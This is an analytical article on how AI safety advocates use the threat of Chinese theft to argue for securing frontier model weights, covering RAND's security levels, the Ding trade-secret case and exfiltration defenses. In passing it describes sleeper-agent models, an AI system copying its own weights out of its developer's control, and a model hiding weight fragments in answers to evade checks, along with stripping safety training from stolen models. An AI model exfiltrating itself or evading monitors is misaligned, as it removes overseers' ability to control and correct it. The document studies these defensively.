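# AI safety advocates' use of Chinese theft to argue for securing model weights

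## Model weights, the threat of theft and the argument from China

The China-theft argument holds that governments should ensure that advanced AI models are better protected, because the Chinese state will otherwise steal them. Some AI safety researchers and advocacy groups use it, partly because they think it persuades policymakers who are unmoved by other warnings. Others who want the same protection think the argument does more harm than good. Much of their disagreement is about politics and diplomacy, but it starts from technical facts about what a thief would take and how difficult the theft would be.

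### What a stolen copy is worth

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over and over until the model's outputs fit the training data. The final weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US policy research organization RAND (2024), describes weights as an attractive target because stealing them lets a thief avoid the work of building a frontier model. That work takes huge amounts of computing power and data, and considerable engineering skill. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout into which the numbers fit, and computing power to run the model. The thief might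 be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Stolen weights lose value over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research methods, reported that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a stolen model without theft would take roughly 35% of the original computation after one year and an eighth after two. The study also distinguishes between stealing weights and stealing methods, which people often conflate. A thief can use stolen weights at once, whereas stolen methods help the thief build later models, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply them.

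Theft also defeats a model's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as input filters, logs and bans on abusive accounts, run on the developer's servers, so a thief who runs the copy elsewhere can leave them out. Others, such as refusing to help with a weapon, are trained into the weights. The thief can weaken these by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples in which it complies. RAND judged it "eminently feasible" to abuse a stolen model with no restrictions or monitoring. The developer cannot patch or recall the copy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government would handle an AI crisis, therefore called for protections against theft to be in place before anyone develops a sufficiently capable system. It warned that a leak could badly weaken the government's ability to respond.

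### RAND's five security levels

The terms "SL3" and "SL5" in this debate come from a scale in RAND's 2024 report. RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the people, time and money behind them, then defined a security level that should defeat each category. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Rough size of such an attack | Example of a measure |
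|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Requiring multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storing weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Letting staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
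| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Capping in hardware how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | Keeping weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

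In the SL4 example, the hardware limits how fast data can leave. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and at a limit of, say, one megabyte per second, copying out a single terabyte would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team that long to notice. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about such a cap. Some thought it would be extremely useful and barely inconvenience legitimate users, while others thought it would be ineffective and would harm ordinary service.

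Such disagreement is typical at the top of the scale. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and they largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND also words its claims more cautiously as the levels rise. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the attacks in its category, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly" claim to do so. The upper levels are informed guesses because nobody has tested them against the attackers they describe.

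RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that a state gives its highest priority. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 against China therefore depends on how high a priority it is for Beijing, which outsiders can only estimate.

### Where developers stand

In *Security*, an undated talk on data centers and model weights on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers' levels on this scale are not publicly stated anywhere. The speaker added that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, though less and less often. If that was right, the developers involved did not fully meet SL2, because RAND's benchmark for that level calls for keeping weights off local devices.

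RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the top security level, was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Work published in 2026 suggests that SL5 is still some way off. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices at the lower levels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues issued the first revision of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group working toward the same goal. RAND had also called in 2024 for specialized, tamper-resistant hardware to hold weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, still lists such a module as something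 to design and build.

### What thieves have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The main AI theft case in the American courts in 2026 concerned material other than model weights. But weights have leaked. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND did not attribute either to a foreign state.

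RAND noted that the most advanced hacking groups usually stay inside a network for years before being found, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen a model. It is also no evidence that somebody has, so an advocate who treats it as a sign of Chinese success is not arguing from evidence.

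Trade-secret theft has a fuller record, and the most cited case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to prosecutors, he began stealing confidential files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The thousands of pages he took described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models, rather than the weights that training produces.

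A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, welcomed the verdict as a landmark, and its *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) described Ding as stealing "on behalf of the Chinese government". On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage law requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of either. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, which is quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer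 Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding's sentence was light. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, but Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on September 1 Chhabria gave him one year less a day, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The US executive branch nonetheless imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

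An advocate can still fairly cite the Ding case as proof that an insider at a leading AI company took valuable secrets with a Chinese venture in mind. The case no longer shows that the Chinese government ordered the theft, or that Ding knew it would help that government. It also does not bear directly on weights, because securing Google's models would not have protected documents that engineers read in the course of their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that such know-how is much harder to contain, since it is spread across code, conversations and people's memories.

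Distillation transfers some of a model's capability without taking its weights. A developer collects the model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation among the standard ways to make a model cheaper to run, and they credit it with part of the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. RAND's 2024 report lists it among the 38 ways of attacking a model. Whether it is ordinary engineering or an attack depends on whose model supplies the answers and whether its owner agreed. In either case, the copying goes through the service that the developer sells to the public, so an isolated weight store does not prevent it. Limits on how many queries one account can make, which RAND places at SL3, might help. Because distillation leaves the original weights where they were, a dispute over it is not evidence that China is stealing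 weights.

### The argument, step by step

Spelled out in full, the China-theft argument has five premises.

1. Frontier AI models give, or soon will give, large military, intelligence or economic advantages to whoever can run them.
2. A thief who copies the weights gains those capabilities cheaply, permanently and without the safeguards.
3. The Chinese government has the means to mount serious operations against American developers, and wants their models enough to do so.
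4. The developers' present defenses would not stop such operations, and companies will not build adequate ones without pressure or help from government.
5. A stolen frontier model in Chinese hands would do enough harm to justify what better security costs.

Advocates conclude that the US government should either require frontier developers to protect their weights against leading states or help them do it. On RAND's scale, that means SL4 or SL5.

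The second premise is the strongest, though a thief who already has a model nearly as good gains little from the copy. The first is partly a forecast, but its supporters can reasonably answer that SL5 takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof will start too late. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort for much the same reason, though the threats Nevo lists range from sophisticated state hackers to weaker attackers whom AI will strengthen.

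For the third premise, the evidence that China has the means is much stronger than the evidence that it has the intent. RAND cites 2023 testimony in which the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. That many hackers could surely supply the hundred specialists of an SL4-type operation. It is less clear whether anyone has assigned them to an AI company's weights, and the Ding ruling removed what had looked like the best public evidence on that point.

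Gekker and colleagues support the fourth premise, writing that AI companies face threats from states that no single company can handle. Their experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if governments follow the advice. RAND had the paper independently reviewed for that reason. RAND's 2024 finding about SL5 also supports the premise.

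People who accept the other premises may still disagree about the fifth, which requires weighing the sacrifices that security demands against the harm theft would cause. RAND acknowledges that SL4 and SL5 demand real sacrifices of productivity and convenience, but people judge the harm from theft differently. A defense official may count the loss of an American lead, while a safety researcher may care more that a dangerous model is now running somewhere without its safeguards, whoever stole it. Only the third and fifth premises mention China, and the argument still works if "some capable attacker" takes its place, so there is also a case for weight security that does not depend on China.

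### Three things "tactical" can mean

An advocate's choice to open with China rests on a belief about audiences that is not among the five premises. Wasil and colleagues illustrate this belief in a fictional scenario in which an AI system escapes human control. The national security officials in the story have heard of the danger and do not dismiss it, but they rank it below other concerns, including risks from China. An advocate who expects to meet such officials has an obvious motive to start with what they already fear.

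Critics call this argument tactical, but the word covers very different conduct. Suppose three advocates each tell the same Senate staffer that China will steal America's best AI models.

One advocate believes the threat of China stealing model weights is real and counts it among the gravest dangers AI poses. The advocate stresses it to a staffer who cares about China, much as a doctor might talk to a runner about knees. The staffer can check the claim against the evidence and has no other reason to object.

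The next advocate also believes it but is far more afraid that AI systems will escape human control, and raises China first because the staffer would dismiss that bigger fear. Everything this advocate says is sincere, but the staffer may misunderstand what the advocate wants. The staffer may then support a policy that addresses the Chinese threat but makes loss of control more likely, such as a faster American program with better security.

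The last advocate thinks Chinese theft is unlikely or would hardly matter, but raises it because it persuades people. That is deception, even if it leads to a good law.

All three say the same sentence to the staffer. Someone reading a transcript of the meeting could not tell them apart without also knowing how each ranks the dangers when speaking to other audiences.

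## How AI safety advocates came to argue from Chinese theft

AI safety researchers were asking developers to guard their models well before they made China the main reason. *Information security*, a reading list on the EA Forum, goes back to a 2019 post that recommended security careers as a way to reduce global catastrophic risk. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement to which many of these researchers belong. Over the next few years, they wrote about almost anyone as a possible thief, and they usually feared the spread of a dangerous system rather than the loss of an American lead.

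### Many thieves and many reasons, 2022 to early 2024

In May 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, made the case for better security in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They expected companies and states to compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. Those who fell behind would have a strong motive to hack those in front. A careless group that obtained AGI by theft might then cause a catastrophe that the original developer would have avoided. Better security would make theft harder and relieve some of the competitive pressure on the leading developers.

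Ladish and Heim listed China, the United States, Russia and Israel as states that already acted as if AI could improve their weapons, and they mentioned Chinese hackers who had targeted more than 100 American drone companies. But the break-ins they described at greatest length had other culprits. One used spyware from the Israeli firm NSO Group, and teenagers were probably behind two more, at Twitter and the chipmaker Nvidia.

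Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and sat on Anthropic's board, gave his own opinions in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023). He proposed that the government require especially strict cyber, physical and personnel security for frontier models, including during training, so that dangerous models would not spread by accident. That proposal did not mention China. He also proposed export controls on frontier models that would apply to every foreign buyer. He deliberately left out subsidies to strengthen American AI because he had come to weakly suspect that they would do more harm than good by bringing powerful AI sooner. Another 2023 proposal, *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI*, described insiders as the most capable attackers and included the escape of a misaligned AI system among the threats that security should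 address.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the broadest version of the case in an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He said that in almost every story he could tell of AI going well, nobody evil steals the weights. A thief could train the safeguards out, so security mattered whichever danger one feared most. It was the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, who brought up China, objecting that Beijing could easily afford a theft even if security raised the price to a billion dollars. Karnofsky replied that thieves sometimes botch difficult jobs, and that a few months' delay could matter a great deal.

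By February 2024, Chinese espionage had become the leading example. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) began his examples with two thefts he attributed to China, of designs for the F-35 fighter and of 22 million US government personnel records. He thought developers needed SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, because he expected the best state hackers to prioritize AI companies. However, he still explained the harm from theft in terms of AI safety. His team had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars, and a thief could do the same to a far more capable one. He also expected thieves to be more reckless than the average developer, since anyone desperate enough to steal a model would probably hurry to use it.

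Ladish was speaking to a conference of effective altruists, few of whom needed to hear about China to take AI risk seriously. Safety researchers were already using Chinese theft to explain the problem to one another, whatever happened later in Washington.

### Aschenbrenner puts China first

Earlier advocates had put other reasons ahead of Chinese theft, but in June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put it first. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that American developers were handing the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He compared those secrets to the blueprints of bombers and submarines, and said the companies guarded them like ordinary business software.

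He thought stealing the weights of GPT-4 would not help China much, but stealing the weights of a future AGI would. Research methods, in his view, needed protection immediately, because developers were already working out the methods AGI would depend on.

Aschenbrenner based his case for methods on a rough calculation. He estimated that better algorithms increase what a given amount of computing power can do by about half an order of magnitude, or a little over threefold, each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later arrived at nearly the same figure. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth ten times the computing power, and a four-year lead a hundred times. Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls on chips had raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. By his estimates, stealing one year's worth of methods would therefore roughly cancel out the controls.

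Aschenbrenner most feared that China would steal a model that could do AI research by itself, just as an American company was about to use thousands of copies of it to build much better models very quickly. China could then do the same, even if its own researchers had been far behind. The American lead would disappear, and both countries would rush ahead, each afraid to spend time on safety. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave room to deal with the dangers of superintelligence, for instance by spending six extra months on alignment research, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

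Safety is therefore part of Aschenbrenner's reasoning, although he writes mostly about national rivalry. He also warned that terrorists and rogue states could steal an unprotected model, and he called security the first line of defense against a misaligned one. Ladish and Heim had likewise argued that security would ease competitive pressure. But they worried about careless thieves of any kind, whereas Aschenbrenner usually named the Chinese state as the thief and made an American victory one of his goals. Scholars of securitization have since criticized this shift.

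Aschenbrenner addressed the objection that heavy security would slow American companies down. He argued that a company accepting a 10% slowdown on its own might lose to its competitors, but if every American company accepted it, the country would keep 90% of its pace and its discoveries wouldn't be stolen. He thought only the government could provide this level of security, with isolated data centers, security clearances and researchers working in rooms built for classified material.

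He also predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The 24 months ended in June 2026. The forecast is hard to check because an idea that someone remembers and passes on leaves much less trace than a copied file. He acknowledged that Chinese leaders probably did not yet take AGI seriously enough to make their greatest effort, which is a large concession about their intent.

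### Spring 2025: the national security case divides

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a national security lens was the most effective way to deal with AI's challenges, but unlike Aschenbrenner, they rejected the goal of keeping weights safe from China. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

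Their reason is a theory of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this theory, if one country tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, and because each side knows this, neither should dare to try. Deterrence works only if each side can see into the other's projects and damage them. Spying therefore helps keep the peace, and heavy security around American AI might provoke the attack it was meant to withstand. Their sample ladder of escalation even lists the theft of weights as a form of covert sabotage, less serious than an open cyberattack.

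Hendrycks and colleagues also had practical objections. Closing every route a top intelligence service could use might take years, they wrote. At most American AI companies, by their account, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. They argued that driving these people out would send talent abroad, and instead proposed security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, through vetting staff, limiting access to weights and sharing government intelligence about hackers. They considered the public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction potentially a much greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower.

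Other writers that spring included Chinese theft in their forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field. In the story, China's intelligence services expect only one good chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company will tighten its defenses afterward. China's leaders must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one, at the risk that OpenBrain's security improves first.

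*Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement by Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has China steal the second model, Agent-2, in early 2027. The forecast relies partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. They strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, though people who attend such workshops may worry more than others in their field. Dean also explained why research methods are harder to protect than weights. A spy would need to smuggle out only about a kilobyte of the most important findings each month, compared with about two terabytes for a model. By those figures the methods are about two billion times smaller, though Dean gives the ratio as only a million. A separate part of the forecast estimates the chance that an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control.

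Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy. A policymaker might still remember the Chinese theft better than the probabilities. But a critic who calls the scenario a tactical use of the argument would have to show that they included the theft for its effect, and their account of how they wrote it gives no sign of that.

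*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) addressed the government most directly. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. They covered espionage, hardware supply, staff vetting and physical attacks on data centers, with a separate part on controlling AI systems themselves. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they spent a year on the research. Edouard Harris told the magazine that dozens of data centers might be impossible to refit for the security they would need.

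The magazine's headline focused on Chinese espionage, though the document also dealt with loss of control. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority*, an article for security readers, treated safety research in a similar way. It cited experiments with "sleeper agents", models that behave well in testing and badly afterward, as methods China could use to sabotage American AI. Safety researchers had studied such models mainly because they feared that an AI system might deceive its own developers. An argument can narrow in this way as it passes from one writer to the next, even if none of them planned it.

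### From essays to Congress

In June 2025, leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, endorsed the bill. In the announcement, *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*, MacKenzie wrote that the bill's purpose was to protect AI companies from "foreign adversaries". MacKenzie cited Gladstone's findings on sabotage and stolen weights but left out what the Harrises had written about controlling AI.

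ARI endorsed a bill whose sponsors had China in mind, and it chose words they would like, but it did not claim that China was stealing models. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that AI infrastructure inevitably becomes more of a target as the economy and national security come to depend on it, and that the bill would strengthen lab security. The announcement mentions China only in the name of the committee.

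Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, was much blunter in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), published in *War on the Rocks*, a publication for defense specialists. He feared that China might gain a "strategic monopoly on global power", either through its own research or with the help of espionage and sabotage. He wanted the government to sort AI models by danger and treat the most dangerous as state secrets, with audited data centers and staff with security clearances. Models that posed little risk would stay unregulated.

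Arnold grows more confident as the article goes on. Near the start he writes that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely" targeting American AI companies, and by the middle he describes the companies as under active siege. In between he relies on Gladstone's judgment that Chinese spies probably already had access to important material, including weights. He then cites general warnings from the FBI and one specific case, that of Linwei Ding. Aschenbrenner had called the same case probably the tip of the iceberg. Since Judge Chhabria's ruling in August 2026, neither writer can use the case as an example of spying for Beijing.

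### Did advocates choose the argument for its effect?

The strongest evidence on this question is an advocate's own statement of strategy. Wording that changes with the audience is weaker evidence, and a critic's inference about motives is the weakest.

Open statements of strategy are easy to find. Arnold wrote that a national security framing might win enough support from defense-minded lawmakers to overcome resistance to regulation. That is a judgment about persuasion, but he also seemed to believe in the threat, and he is an academic rather than a member of a safety group. In the collection from 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested to the policy researcher Tantum Collins that cybersecurity could unite a broad coalition because it appeals to people worried about extinction as well as those worried about adversary states or terrorists, and Collins agreed. They were discussing why different groups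 might support the same rule, and neither proposed putting the argument about China first.

The frankest advice came between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration, and was addressed to AI safety projects that would soon have to deal with a Republican administration. It was based on a forecast that national security would dominate AI policy for four years, with economic interests almost as important. The administration was expected to avoid rules that burdened companies and to have little interest in a treaty whose only purpose was safety. The advice was therefore that projects should emphasize the goals they shared with American national interests.

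One example was lab cybersecurity, justified as a way to protect advanced American intellectual property. Another was tracking the supply of chips, because it would reduce smuggling to China and give the government skills it would need for safety. Projects were also advised to describe specific, near-term national security dangers rather than existential risk in general, and to present their proposals as a defense of American values and individual liberty. They should favor policies that limited Chinese access to frontier AI while building up the government's abilities. Agreement with US security and economic interests was to be only a "moderate priority" in choosing new proposals, but no new project should advocate anything that openly conflicted with them.

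This advice goes beyond vocabulary, since it covers which policies projects should drop as well as how they should describe the ones they keep. It does not require lying. The overlap it describes is real, and an advocate who followed it would resemble the one who sincerely believes Chinese theft is a threat but fears something else more. Because it is only advice, and hardly anyone responded to it in public, it does not show that advocates in general adopted the plan.

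*Making a conservative case for alignment*, from the same November, reported that its authors had been able to raise unusual ideas about AI with lawmakers when these were "properly framed and authentically appealing to conservative principles". By "authentically" they were claiming to share those principles, which matters to their defense. They recommended confronting national security challenges directly, and they found lawmakers receptive to a public-private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to solve alignment. Their main request, though, was for alignment research, so the paper is better evidence for national security framing in general than for the China-theft argument.

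Wording that changes with the audience would be stronger evidence, because it could reveal a gap between what a group believes and what it tells Congress. A critic would have to show the same group telling a congressional office that the danger is China and telling its own supporters that the danger is escaped AI. ARI's announcement is not enough on its own, since any lobbyist endorsing a bill from a committee on the Chinese Communist Party would mention foreign adversaries, and Carson's remarks would have suited an audience with no interest in China. Ladish's record suggests the opposite, since he used his Chinese examples with an audience of fellow effective altruists. Aschenbrenner discussed rivalry with China and the danger of misaligned AI in the same public essay, which either audience could read.

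Some effective altruists suspect that colleagues in Washington became hawkish because it is damaging there to say that AI will be enormously powerful but that there is no hurry to beat China to it. This is plausible, but much of their evidence is hearsay, as they acknowledge. Others recall that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank with ties to the movement, did early work to debunk exaggerated claims about Chinese AI. At least some of the hawks may simply believe that a superintelligence loyal to the Chinese government would be about as bad as one that nobody controls, which would give them a sincere reason to put the threat from China first. People who call the security argument a pretext usually overlook this possibility.

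Some advocates said publicly that they recommended national security language because they expected it to work. But the evidence does not show that the most forceful proponents of the China-theft argument disbelieved it.

### Advocates who argue from other dangers

PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have built their public campaigns on the danger that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI, and none of them has made Chinese theft central to its case. They want governments to agree on limits to the development of superintelligent AI.

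Advocates' goals help explain whether they argue from Chinese theft. China would have to sign any agreement to halt or limit superintelligence, and a campaign that presents China chiefly as a thief makes such an agreement look foolish. Advocates who have given up on treaties have less to lose by making that argument. The post-election advice was that treaties concerned only with safety were unlikely to succeed under Trump. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a voluntary halt would collapse because each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They still hoped the United States and China would cooperate to keep AI chips away from terrorists, much as rival powers have cooperated over nuclear material. This fits their decision to base the case for weight security on the threat from terrorists and insiders.

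Advocates can want strong protection for weights without leading with China, as Muehlhauser did in 2023. The danger that PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI emphasize gives them their own reason to want it, because if a thief can copy weights out of a data center, an AI system may be able to copy out its own.

### The argument in 2026

By 2026 people outside the safety movement were making the argument at least as loudly, and many of them meant a different kind of theft. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank close to President Trump, gives a prominent place to distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. It traces the concern to early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and reports followed that OpenAI had found signs of copying. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood testified for the institute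 before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (Mahmood 2026). He repeated the committee's finding that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation, and cited material on distillation that Google and Anthropic had published in February.

Anthropic, where Ladish worked when he wrote about incautious thieves in 2022, now argues for an American lead itself. Its *2028 AI leadership* asks policymakers to tighten controls on computing power for Chinese developers, disrupt distillation and speed up the use of AI in democracies. The company says that it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that a large American lead would help those talks progress. Aschenbrenner had also hoped that a lead would improve safety, though he expected to achieve this by keeping secrets and spending the extra time on research.

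The shift in focus to distillation creates a problem for advocates who took up the China argument to get model weights secured. Securing weights does not prevent distillation, so a lawmaker who has come to think of Chinese theft as distillation may reasonably ask for limits on suspicious accounts and penalties for the companies behind them, but see no need for isolated data centers.

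## The case for leading with Chinese theft

Advocates can defend leading with Chinese theft in five ways. Each defense depends on a condition, so an advocate may be justified in using one but not another.

### The threat is real

The simplest defense is that China does steal technology, so an advocate who talks about it is telling the truth. The Cipher Brief's article on unreleased models cites the Justice Department's 2020 accusation that the telecommunications company Huawei used stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs. It also cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. Arnold adds that the FBI's former director said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. On this view, an advocate who left China out to seem neutral would mislead people more than one who put it first.

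But these figures cover every industry and do not show that China is stealing model weights. A real threat is worth mentioning, but to justify putting it first, an advocate also has to think it is among the most serious dangers or have one of the other four reasons.

### One defense against many attackers

Each of RAND's security levels includes the ones below it, so an advocate who mostly fears criminals or disgruntled employees can cite the threat from China, ask for SL5, and get protection against those other thieves too. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommended strong security around weights so that reckless actors could not steal and deploy unsafe systems, and SL5 would serve that purpose whatever country the thief came from. Thiergart and colleagues write that the defenses against a misaligned AI system "substantially overlap" with those against states.

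Defenses against theft only partly overlap with defenses against misaligned AI. Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, from March 2026, contains no measures specific to misaligned AI and leaves them for later revisions. It also says that the right construction rules for a secure building depend on whether the developer is worried only about theft or also about sabotage and autonomous AI. A developer that has heard only about Chinese thieves might reasonably choose the rules for theft alone. RAND also warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. If a less protected copy of the weights exists, a thief can take that one.

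### A worked example: capping the data that leaves

RAND places a cap on outgoing data at SL4. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that, because weights are so large, such a cap could work against any intruder, even one who controls every server.

But customers' answers leave by the same route. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic in and out of a provider's data centers at often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Suppose a developer sends out 400 gigabytes of text a day and wants to protect a two-terabyte model. If it caps outgoing data at 400 gigabytes a day, an intruder who takes over the whole channel could steal the model in five days.

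The developer can lower the cap by compressing the answers. Redwood Research suggested placing a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model can predict most of each answer, so only the part it would get wrong has to cross. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, shrank answers to roughly 3% of their original size by asking a model to reword them briefly and then using a language model to compress the result. With that reduction, the developer in the example could cut the cap to 12 gigabytes a day. The same theft would then take more than five months, but customers would have to accept shorter, reworded answers.

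An intruder might also hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed that a separate, trusted server check whether the model would have produced each answer. Based on tests with open models much smaller than today's frontier systems, they estimated that this could lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that some very slow leaks still went undetected for at least 250 responses. Leaks that slow may not matter for terabytes of weights, but they could expose a small secret such as a password.

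| Attempt | What the cap does |
|---|---|
| Criminals copy the weights over the network | Delays them, perhaps for months, so the security team has time to notice |
| Chinese state hackers do the same | Delays them as much, unless they can defeat the cap itself |
| An AI system sends out its own weights | Delays it as much, unless it can defeat the cap itself |
| An employee carries the weights out on a drive | Nothing |
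| A spy passes on a research method | Nothing, because the method may fit in a short message |
| An intruder runs the model on the developer's own servers | Very little, because the weights never leave |
| A customer trains a rival model on the answers | Very little, because the answers are ordinary traffic |

The cap works against three different attackers because all of them have to move the same enormous file. But the check on answers only looks for departures from the model's normal behavior, so, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, it offers no defense if the model itself is meant to reveal the weights. Someone who fears a misaligned model more than a Chinese hacker should therefore prefer the cap to the check.

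Nobody knows yet how well a cap would work at a large company. Redwood Research guessed that a cap had about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of being a useful defense even without that guarantee. The writer said they were not a security expert.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits on outgoing data, adopted under a standard meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. The standard explicitly excludes states that target the company, so Anthropic did not need the Chinese threat to justify a cap. But it was relying partly on noticing and blocking unusual traffic, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that limits how fast data can leave even if nobody notices the theft. Advocates can justify some kind of cap by pointing to criminals, but they have a better reason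 to talk about a state if they want the hardware, given the inconvenience it brings.

### Security takes years to build

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That requires starting now on secure buildings and on chips whose security features take years to design. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggested that SL5 research and development could take five years. Suppose Chinese theft would persuade legislators to act today, while the danger of uncontrolled AI would persuade them only in three years. On that estimate, an advocate who leads with theft would get the security in five years rather than eight.

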